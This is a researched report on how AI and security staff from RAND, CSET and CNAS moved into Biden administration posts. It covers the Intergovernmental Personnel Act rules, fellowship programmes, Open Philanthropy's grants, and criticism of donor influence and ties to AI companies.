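# How staff move from RAND, CSET and CNAS into US government AI roles

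## The three think tanks, the people who moved, and the hiring rules

A think tank is an organisation that researches public policy and tries to be useful to policymakers. In Washington, think-tank staff often take government jobs and later leave them. This is usually called the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the outside organisations that advise, lobby or supply it. After Joe Biden became president in January 2021, his White House hired several specialists in AI and national security from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a young think tank at Georgetown University. Most of them went to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy across departments, or to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. Some have since moved to RAND,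 to universities, or to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

### The organisations

RAND is by far the oldest of the three think tanks. It began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, and in May 1948 it became an independent nonprofit with a single client, the Air Force, according to RAND's own history. It now does commissioned research in nearly every field of policy, some of it classified. It also runs four federally funded research and development centres, which are independent institutes that do analysis for government sponsors. RAND's *About NSRD* lists the Air Force, the Army, the Department of Homeland Security and the central offices of the Pentagon among the sponsors. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts revenue for fiscal 2025 at $469.7 million. The US federal sources it lists add up to about $334 million, or 71 per cent.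 RAND's *Leadership* lists former officials on the board, including Chuck Hagel, a former secretary of defense, and Janet Napolitano, a former secretary of homeland security.

Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 as part of its Walsh School of Foreign Service. In *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the university promised nonpartisan analysis of how AI and other new technologies affect security. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funded the center with a five-year, $55 million grant. The foundation took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had earlier run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies. CSET's *Advisory Board* includes other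 former government officials, such as Joel Meyer, who worked at Homeland Security and is now at Anthropic, and Michael Brown, who led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

Brown also has a role at the third organisation, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence and foreign policy think tank that Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded in 2007. CNAS is the least documented of the three think tanks in this report. Campbell and Ely Ratner, another CNAS veteran, took posts on Asia under Biden. These were general security jobs, even where they involved technology. Michael Horowitz, who had a CNAS affiliation, worked at the Pentagon on emerging military capabilities, which is closer to AI. The three men's exact titles and dates still need checking against official records, so the table below leaves them out. This omission is not evidence that CNAS sent few people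 into AI work.

### Who moved, and where they went

| Person | Before the White House | Government posts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA; founding director of CSET from 2019 | March 2021 to June 2022: coordinator for technology and national security, NSC; deputy director for national security, OSTP; deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security | President and chief executive of RAND since 5 July 2022 |
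| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow, CSET | From 2021: senior director for technology and national security, NSC. Later: deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security, NSC | Head of national security policy, Anthropic (as of September 2025) |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow, CSET, from May 2019 (unofficial date) | Director for technology and national security, NSC (dates unclear); senior advisor to the secretary of commerce for critical and emerging technologies, from August 2023 (unofficial date) | Distinguished technology fellow, Institute for Progress |
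| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor; senior fellow at CSET and director of its CyberAI project | 2021 to 2025: director for technology and national security, NSC; then White House special advisor for AI | Professor, Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies |
| Andrew Lohn | Information scientist, RAND; then CSET | 2023: director for emerging technology, NSC | Senior fellow at CSET, leading the CyberAI project (as of April 2026) |
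| Jeff Alstott | Programme manager, IARPA | Director for technology and national security, NSC; assistant director for technology competition and risks, OSTP (dates unclear) | Founding director, RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy (as of April 2025); present post unconfirmed |

Jason Matheny, who now runs RAND, joined the White House from CSET, and RAND hired him as he left. OECD's *Jason Matheny* lists his jobs in the order IARPA, CSET, the White House, RAND, and RAND (2022) announced his appointment on 7 June 2022. According to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024), he held his three White House titles at the same time. The dates of his service there come from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). A biography from ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University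 of Maryland, describes him as a senior civil servant in the Biden administration. That is an odd label for a deputy assistant to the president, and it leaves unclear how the White House hired him.

Chhabra joined the NSC at the start of the administration, as CSET reported at the time, and later held Matheny's former title of coordinator. He was at Anthropic by September 2025, when he gave the interview in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

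Khan's record is the least complete. The Department of Commerce's *Saif Khan; Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies* establishes his title there, though *Saif Khan*, from his present employer, the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives it as "Counselor" and adds a period advising the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The only dates come from me.sh's *Saif M. Khan*, an unofficial profile, and deserve little weight. According to a second ARLIS biography, Khan was a visiting professor at the Maryland laboratory while he was a director at the NSC. This overlap is consistent with a loan from the university, but no public source establishes who paid him.

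The order of Buchanan's posts comes from his introduction at a think-tank event, in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). The source for his Johns Hopkins chair is a bookseller's author page, AbeBooks' *Ben Buchanan*. Lohn now leads the CyberAI project that Buchanan ran before he left for the White House. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026) dates Lohn's NSC service to 2023.

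Alstott is the exception, since he seems not to have come from a think tank. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott* describes him as a member of the intelligence community while he was an NSC director, which suggests the White House borrowed him from another part of government. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025) lists his RAND post. In November 2026 RAND's *Staff* did not list him among the leaders of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, so he may have moved again.

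Five of the six people in the table went into government from CSET. None went straight from RAND to the White House; Lohn had worked at RAND but left it for CSET first. RAND appears mainly as a place officials go after government. Matheny and Alstott both went there, and in March 2026 RAND put another former official, Matan Chorev, in charge of its work on global and emerging risks (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). We can't calculate a rate from six well-known careers. The nearest thing to a count comes from Pirate Wires, a technology publication that traced 35 former Biden staff whose work had involved AI policy. It found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry.

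### Four ways in

An outside expert can reach a federal AI job by several routes, and they differ in who pays the salary and whose rules apply.

| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointment | The federal government | The president or the appointee's agency head, who can usually dismiss them at will | Federal conflict-of-interest law; public financial disclosure for senior posts |
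| Ordinary hiring | The employing agency | Agency managers, under civil service rules | Federal conflict-of-interest law; disclosure depends on the post |
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) | The home employer or the agency; the agency may bear all, some or none of the cost | The agency that borrows the person | Most federal conflict-of-interest law, with the home employer's finances counting as a conflict |
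| Outside fellowship | Often the fellowship body, out of its donors' money | The office that hosts the fellow | Depends on the fellow's legal status, which may itself be an IPA loan |

The Horizon fellowship, a programme of the Horizon Institute for Public Service that places technology specialists in government and think tanks, belongs in the last row. Of the people in the first table, only Buchanan and Lohn have a confirmed route, and both came on IPA loans. (CSET's *Andrew Lohn* calls his an "Interdepartmental" Personnel Act agreement, an evident slip.)

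Congress passed the IPA in 1970 to let federal agencies temporarily swap staff with universities, nonprofits and other governments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) treats the three think tanks differently. Universities qualify automatically, which covers CSET because Georgetown employs its staff. Federally funded research centres also qualify if they are on a list kept by the National Science Foundation, which helps RAND. A free-standing nonprofit such as CNAS needs a federal agency to certify that advising or doing research for governments is one of its main functions. Staff must have held a career job with their home employer for at least 90 days. A loan can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it by two more.

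The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, sets out the working rules in its guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Someone on loan may lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but may not write a federal employee's annual rating or take disciplinary action. Earlier guidance was looser, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) that it simply allowed borrowed staff to supervise federal employees. OPM also tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs, because the programme is not meant for changing careers.

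GAO examined four agencies, including the Pentagon and NASA but not the White House, and found that people on loan from outside made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce there in every year from 2016 to 2020. OPM lacked complete data for the government as a whole and rejected GAO's advice to collect them, so nobody can say how many AI specialists came in this way.

### Buchanan's loan

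The Washington Examiner obtained documents on Buchanan's hiring under the Freedom of Information Act. It reported that Matheny used the IPA to bring Buchanan from CSET and assigned him to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

Under the regulation, this kind of arrangement starts with a written agreement between the employee, the home institution and the agency. Most borrowed staff come on a "detail", which means they remain employees of the home institution. If Georgetown had ended Buchanan's employment, the loan would have ended automatically. The agency and the university negotiate how to split the costs, and OPM advises that the side that benefits more should pay more. In Buchanan's case, taxpayers paid, and Georgetown's role was closer to administering the payroll.

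Section 209 of the federal criminal code normally forbids anyone but the US government to pay an executive-branch employee for doing the job. *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), a memo to agency ethics officials from Robert Cusick, then director of the Office of Government Ethics, explains the rule and its exceptions. The section itself exempts money from state governments, including state universities. Georgetown is private, so this exemption does not cover it. However, the IPA expressly lets the lending organisation pay some or all of the salary, and the Justice Department's informal advice was that section 209 does not override this.

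Section 208, the most important conflict-of-interest rule here, bars officials from taking a personal and substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. The home institution of someone on loan still counts as an employer, so Buchanan could not have steered a contract to Georgetown without a waiver. University staff on leave may, however, work on rules of general application that affect their university, as long as the rules affect other universities in the same way. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he was on leave from his professorship, complied with all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

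Cusick lists the employer's finances among the things the rule covers, but not the investments of the employer's donors. Critics of these hires object to those investments, since Moskovitz, whose foundation funded CSET, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Whether someone on loan must publicly disclose their finances depends on the job they fill. Someone in an established post that normally requires a public financial report must file one after serving more than 60 days in a year. An expert on loan with ad hoc duties generally doesn't have to, though the agency may ask for a confidential report.

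If a foundation funds a fellowship programme that pays someone to work in a government office, and the office repays nothing, the foundation is paying for that person's government work. Buchanan's arrangement was different, because public money covered his pay. But an IPA loan doesn't guarantee public funding. The agency may repay none of the cost, and a grant-funded nonprofit could lend its staff on those terms, with its donors in effect paying for the official. Only the reimbursement clause in each agreement can settle who paid, and it is hard to judge any of these hires without seeing it.

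The law is less strict about leaving government. Section 208 also covers job negotiations, so once Matheny was negotiating with RAND, he had to stay out of matters that would directly affect RAND's finances unless he had a waiver. Section 207 limits what officials may do for a new employer after they leave, and it generally covers people who came on IPA loans. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific contract, grant or case they handled personally. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on representing others before their old agency. Neither restriction stops a former official from taking a job at a think tank or an AI company, or from advising colleagues there on how the government works.

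## The case for using think tanks as a route into government

Much of the advice to go through a think tank comes from organisations with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. The best known of these organisations is 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. It argues that government has too few technical staff and that people can prepare to fill the gap by working at a think tank.

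### The argument

The US government has too few people who understand AI. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) reports that senior officials said they struggled to find qualified people, and that speakers made the same complaint at every national security and technology conference its staff attended. Horizon's 2026 call for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, carried by the listings site Opportunity Desk, also described a lack of government staff with expertise in AI and cybersecurity as a "consistent bottleneck". Careers advisers and recruiters have reasons to stress a shortage, so the government's own hiring is better evidence. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, a plan to bring in about 1,000 technologists for one or two years each (Euronews, 2025).

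Chances to change policy also come without much warning. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours' main guide to the field since November 2025, calls such moments "policy windows". When COVID-19 opened one, longtime biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers almost overnight. People who take up a subject only when it reaches the news may be too late.

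Officials in a hurry can use only the people and proposals already at hand, and often there are none. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy used to gather ideas for the president's State of the Union address. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* (2026), he says he wanted each think tank to send him a book of its year's work, with the sentence the president would say, the reasoning behind each policy and the experts' phone numbers. Instead he had to find out for himself whether anyone had written on the subject.

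Think tanks can supply expertise, contacts and drafts, mainly because their staff have time. *Working at a DC policy think tank*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum from early in the Biden administration, includes a former State Department official's recollection that colleagues learned nothing new in government and relied on what they knew when they arrived. The contacts matter just as much, since new administrations hire heavily from think tanks. According to the guide, more than 60 per cent of assistant secretaries at the State Department early in the Obama administration came from them. At least 66 current or former employees of the conservative Heritage Foundation had joined the first Trump administration by January 2018.

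Todd Moss is a former State Department official who now runs a nonprofit on energy poverty. In Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, he recalls taking a plan for a new federal development finance agency to Bob Corker, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In their first meeting, Corker called it a terrible idea. Moss and his co-author came back with answers, and by the third conversation Corker's aide was suggesting improvements. The plan became the blueprint for the US Development Finance Corporation. This took several private meetings and a willingness to change the proposal, which are easier for someone whose job allows for them.

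CSET is the model case in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*. Its researchers began studying AI export controls, data protection and cybersecurity in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. When the government wanted expertise they were ready: they testified to Congress on hardware export controls, and Matheny became a White House adviser. (80,000 Hours discloses there that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation that paid for CSET.)

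### What the guides advise

Both guides base their advice on career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make a person more useful in later jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests judging a job by whom you would meet, what you would learn about how Washington works, which skills you would practise and how the job would look to later employers. It also counts flexibility as career capital, which a campaign donation or an internship with a member of Congress can reduce by improving your prospects in one party and harming them in the other.

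The Forum guide has a similar list but puts more weight on sponsors, meaning senior colleagues who advance a junior person's career and sometimes take that person with them into government. It also points out that a few good papers can make someone a recognised expert.

80,000 Hours tells beginners not to hold out for AI jobs, because an intern who answers phones in a congressional office may gain more than someone in an AI post with few contacts. The Forum guide likewise recommends applying widely and combining AI with another subject, such as federal research funding. But 80,000 Hours says people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years should probably work on AI sooner, and choose a short master's degree over a doctorate, or take a fellowship that gets them into government quickly.

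Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, advises nearly everyone to specialise early. He told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that in most fields he might suggest starting broad, but AI changes too fast for anyone to stay an expert for long. A newcomer who picks a neglected question can therefore become a leading authority on it fairly quickly. He added that credentials still help when public debate turns into meetings with policymakers.

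80,000 Hours advises building career capital first, then moving to a job with more direct influence. According to the Forum guide, junior researchers typically leave think tanks after two or three years anyway, because think tanks depend on project funding and have few jobs between assistant and programme director. Leadership posts almost always require serious government or policy experience. Think tanks therefore have good reason to rehire former junior staff who have since served in government, and this ordinary hiring pattern explains much of the revolving door.

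For some people, the advisers recommend other jobs over think tanks. 80,000 Hours considers three years on a congressional staff a better sign of practical know-how than three years at a think tank. In an older guide, it recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington.

### The training programmes

The Forum guide also says that most think-tank programmes are short of money, so an applicant who brings outside funding can avoid much of the competition. Fellowships provide that funding, along with training and introductions.

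| Programme | Open to | Terms | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellowship | Recent graduates to people with 12 or more years' experience | 6 or 12 months, with possible renewal; base salary from $78,000 to over $190,000 | More than 80 fellows placed since 2022; over 90 per cent of alumni went on to full-time policy or government jobs |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | Final-year students to experienced policy staff | Part-time and remote, September to May; up to $100,000 in career funding | No placement figures found |
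| RAND Technology and Security Policy Fellowship | Undergraduates to mid-career professionals | Usually 6 months, renewable up to 3 years; US stipends from $40,000 to $200,000 | Names of later employers, without numbers |

Horizon wants applicants who know a technology well, but it doesn't require policy experience. Its call for 2027, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes a selection process of written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March on how the federal government works and how to write a memo. They then spend about two months finding a host in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank. The host directs their work and Horizon pays them, an arrangement critics object to. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so the least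 experienced start there.

The figure of more than 80 placements comes from a recruitment notice, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Horizon's Career Accelerator is for people who need less than a full-time placement. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) gives the example of a mid-career professional who needs money and connections during a 3- to 12-month change of field.

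Open Philanthropy gave Matheny $2.5 million to spend at RAND as he chose, and he divided it between a new technology policy training programme and a research fund. The foundation did not name the programme, but the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship fits the description. RAND's *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* describes the fellowship's aim as developing "new generations of policy analysts and implementors". Fellows do their own research with a RAND mentor and can spend up to a day a week on work for clients. They must also be able to get a security clearance, which 80,000 Hours considers a valuable credential in its own right.

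Former staff of the RAND centre that ran the fellowship have gone to the NSC, the Pentagon, Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. RAND's job advertisement, *AI Policy Research Resident*, lists these destinations alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it gives no numbers, so we can't tell from it whether more former staff went into government or the AI industry.

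CNAS runs a fellowship for people who already have careers. CNAS (2026) lists among its Shawn Brimley Next Generation National Security Fellows an intelligence specialist from the State Department, a strategist from the software company Palantir and an associate director from RAND. The programme may help them move later, but it serves more as a network than as a way into government. According to *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, a Washington fellowship run by the research group GovAI gives both newcomers and experienced professionals a supervised research project and introductions to experts.

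### How well the argument holds up

The shortage looks real, but technical knowledge alone won't fix it. Chilson has watched engineers propose laws as if they would run like code, forgetting that a state attorney general, a judge and a company's compliance officer may each read the text differently. Moss thinks someone who arrives as the world's leading expert is unlikely to change policy. He values people who can turn expert analysis into a page that an official will read more highly, and says he never saw a regression table in government. Both accounts support some apprenticeship in policy before a senior job, but they don't show that a think tank is the best place for it. A congressional office might teach the same lessons faster.

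The success stories are a bigger problem for the argument, because they leave out analysts who prepared for government roles that never opened up. Several of the best-known people also had most of their career capital before any think tank hired them. Matheny had already run IARPA, Buchanan was a Georgetown professor, and Alstott seems to have come from the intelligence agencies. Khan, who went from a CSET research fellowship to the NSC, is much closer to the path the guides describe, and perhaps Lohn is too. That leaves one or two good examples among the six best-known people.

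Timing also complicates the case. Matheny joined the White House more than a year and a half before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics, and a change of president gave him the opening. If the 2020 election had gone the other way, someone with the same papers and contacts might have waited four more years. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that administrations recruit from think tanks that share their politics and that political appointees usually leave when power shifts. It also warned in an older guide that serving one party can hurt a person's chances with the other.

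Fellowships may be less exposed to this. Horizon's past hosts include the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Republicans lead, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. Chilson still sees fewer technology specialists on the right. He thinks this is because engineers who were optimistic about technology chose business and the pessimists chose policy.

Most attempts to influence policy from a think tank fail. Moss, who has spent nearly his whole career trying, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that "the failure rate is huge" and compared the work to venture capital. The 80,000 Hours guide quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, saying much the same. But both are talking about proposals, and a researcher whose proposal fails can still gain contacts and a reputation. If anything,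 a high failure rate outside government strengthens the case for joining it.

The bad ideas that think tanks stop are also hard to count, because they leave nothing to observe. In the comments on *Working at a DC policy think tank*, one of its authors guessed that more than half of their own impact came from talking officials out of such ideas. The same author admitted that the best-known studies of think-tank influence were not fully satisfying.

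80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior officials with a background in advanced AI. It assumed that a typical entrant had about a 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior post, and concluded that perhaps 200 people should try. On those assumptions, about 180 of them would not reach one. The plan can make sense for a movement, or for a foundation that funds many careers, even if it is a poor bet for each person. 80,000 Hours itself expects the median person in AI policy to have little social impact, and recommends the path because a few might have a great deal.

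No published placement data allow a comparison between think tanks and other routes into government. Horizon's 90 per cent is the best figure available, but it combines government with other policy jobs, so it could include people who stayed at think tanks. Horizon also chose these people for their ability and interest in public service, so many of them might have found such jobs anyway. Horizon reports that it finds a host for nearly every fellow, which is less surprising given that hosts get a full-time specialist without paying the salary. Nobody has published equivalent figures for the think tanks' ordinary staff. Tech Force recruits go straight into federal service, so they will offer a useful contrast if the government tracks them.

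A fair test would follow both the applicants who got a place and those who narrowly missed one. Defenders of the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a federal scheme for people with advanced degrees, wrote in *Congressional Letter* that fellows were significantly more likely to stay in government than finalists who did not become fellows. They were arguing for the programme, and their comparison covers staying in government, not getting in. Horizon could make a similar comparison for getting in by finding out where the finalists it turns down each year went.

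## The case that a few funders gained too much influence

Critics of these careers object mostly to how they are funded. By late 2023 one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded the think tank where several White House officials had worked, new programmes at the think tank that later hired two of those officials, and fellows in Congress and federal agencies. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put the foundation's total spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million. A donor that funds so many of the available experts may end up deciding which ideas officials hear, even if it makes no requests.

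### The grants

Most of the figures come from the funder. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the decision to launch CSET. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists many later grants, such as *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Two entries, including *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, come from Longterm Wiki, an unofficial database that copies the funder's descriptions. The table covers only AI and emerging technology.

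| Think tank | Date | Amount | Purpose | Left to Matheny's discretion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the center | No | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | No | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support | No | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
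| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, China research centre, research fund | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme and research fund | Yes | Good Ventures |
| RAND | 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Yes | Good Ventures |
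| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as October 2023 | Yes | Good Ventures |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities | No | Longterm Wiki |
| CNAS | September 2018 | $400,352 | Outreach on technological risk | No | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's work on AI and security | No | Open Philanthropy |
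| CNAS | September 2021 | $101,187 over 18 months | Working group on military AI | No | Longterm Wiki |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.15 million over three years | AI policy and governance | No | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | After July 2022 | $8.32 million over three years | AI policy and governance | No | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | Date unclear | $24,350 | Planning for AI governance projects | No | Open Philanthropy |

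CSET's three grants add up to about $101.9 million. The Washington Examiner reports $97 million for 2019 to 2021, which equals the launch grant plus the $42 million increase that CSET announced in 2021. It is unclear why the totals differ. CNAS received about $14.1 million. RAND received $42 million, of which Matheny could spend $32 million as he chose. Open Philanthropy separately gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity, also at Matheny's discretion. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a second donor, gave about $1 million to RAND's technology centre in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

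These sums mattered much more to CSET than to RAND. The Washington Examiner reports that almost all of CSET's funding in its early years came from Open Philanthropy. The $16 million RAND received in 2023 equals 3 to 4 per cent of its 2025 revenue, though it probably made up a far larger share of the budgets of the technology programmes it funded.

Open Philanthropy openly wanted to place people, and listed preparing staff, students and affiliates for "key roles within the policy community" among CSET's goals. CSET staff who moved into the White House were doing what their funder had hoped for from the start, and CSET itself cited former staff at the NSC and OSTP as a success in 2021. But the foundation also worried that CSET might do harm by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI, which doesn't fit well with the claim that it set out in 2019 to get AI regulated.

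### What Politico reported in 2023

Politico published an article about AI fellows in October 2023 and another about RAND in December, and later critics often treat them as one story. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the October article for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. In her account, Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a closely related issue, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, Homeland Security,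 the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

The December article concerned Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Politico described RAND researchers as key influences on the order's requirements. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that, according to the article, a senior RAND information scientist and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, the part on AI safety. VentureBeat gives Jeff Alstott that job title.

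RAND has described its role more modestly. Cruz wrote that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with it, and that a spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In another statement, RAND denied that Matheny had any role in crafting the order and said that researchers had supplied technical analysis when policymakers asked. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND exists to do research and share it. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a recommendation can take the form of draft text.

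The objection to donor-paid fellows is that they work inside a public office on private pay. RAND's researchers stayed on RAND's payroll and sent ideas to officials, who could use or ignore them, so that objection doesn't apply to them. Todd Moss did much the same with his plan for a development finance agency, and hardly anyone would call that improper. An objection to RAND's role has to be about the think tank's donor or the people its leaders associate with.

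### Two letters from Congress

On 14 December 2023 Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee, and four other members from both parties wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would pay for outside research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) quotes the members' complaints that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. The members asked NIST to award funding transparently and to hold recipients to the standards of other federally funded science.

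The letter names RAND only in a footnote, as an example of research without academic peer review. The press gave RAND much more prominence, as in DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023). The footnote makes a real criticism, though RAND would answer that it runs its own quality reviews, and the criticism does not concern donors. If Politico was right that Open Philanthropy funded a fellow at this committee, that did not stop the committee's leaders from criticising AI safety research.

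In a letter of 13 September 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, criticised RAND directly. He treated the AI order as the next stage of what he called the administration's censorship of social media. Much of the letter is about RAND's Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation. *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (Benton Institute, 2024) summarises his questions, which covered RAND's part in the order, its staff, its federal money and its meetings. He asked for answers within two weeks. RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

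Cruz correctly wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, which matches the two gifts in the table. But he wrongly called the foundation the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also told Matheny that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was no longer true.

### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

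Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust will eventually elect most of the company's board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic in September 2023, named Matheny as one of the first five trustees and described all five as "financially disinterested". He stepped down that December, nine months before Cruz wrote. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's explanation that he wanted to pre-empt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work.

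Cruz's claim was out of date, but he could have made a stronger one. Matheny was still a trustee on 30 October 2023, when Biden signed an order that RAND researchers had helped with. The order set reporting rules for companies like Anthropic. Matheny's reason for leaving suggests that he saw the problem too.

People from all three think tanks have served on the governing bodies of AI companies. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Helen Toner, who worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET, was on the same board. CNAS's chief executive, Richard Fontaine, later joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also had ties to both companies through Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation. VentureBeat reported that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was an OpenAI director until 2021.

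The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz himself was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. His stake had reportedly grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip sales to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them.

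That sequence doesn't show that Buchanan was serving Anthropic. The company's letter came years after he began working on the controls. He told the Washington Examiner that he had spent his entire career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He published a book on cybersecurity and statecraft in 2017, before Anthropic existed. The newspaper conceded that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated his opinions.

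There is better evidence that Open Philanthropy chose people who already agreed with it. In 2019 it wrote that Matheny was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, so it had no need to instruct him afterwards. Most policy philanthropy works this way, and it is legal. But it gives a rich donor's views more weight in government than they would otherwise have, and the conflict-of-interest rules don't address this.

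### Attention to present harms

Critics feared that talk of long-term risk would keep Congress from passing more immediate rules for technology companies, according to Politico, which Lazzaro quotes. VentureBeat reports that they think other subjects suffer, including bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. Matsakis argued that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside "this bubble". In early 2024, the research institute Data & Society took up the House members' complaint in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) and pressed NIST to develop safety methods that protect people's rights.

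However, the Biden White House did not ignore those subjects. It also produced a blueprint for an AI bill of rights, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team*. Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped fund, told VentureBeat that the network was prominent because effective altruists were, until recently, one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them.

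Nevo's explanation is plausible for the experts but less so for the fellows, because a free full-time specialist will affect what a congressional office works on. Whether this displaced work on discrimination or surveillance depends on how many fellows other donors were paying for, and nobody seems to have counted them.

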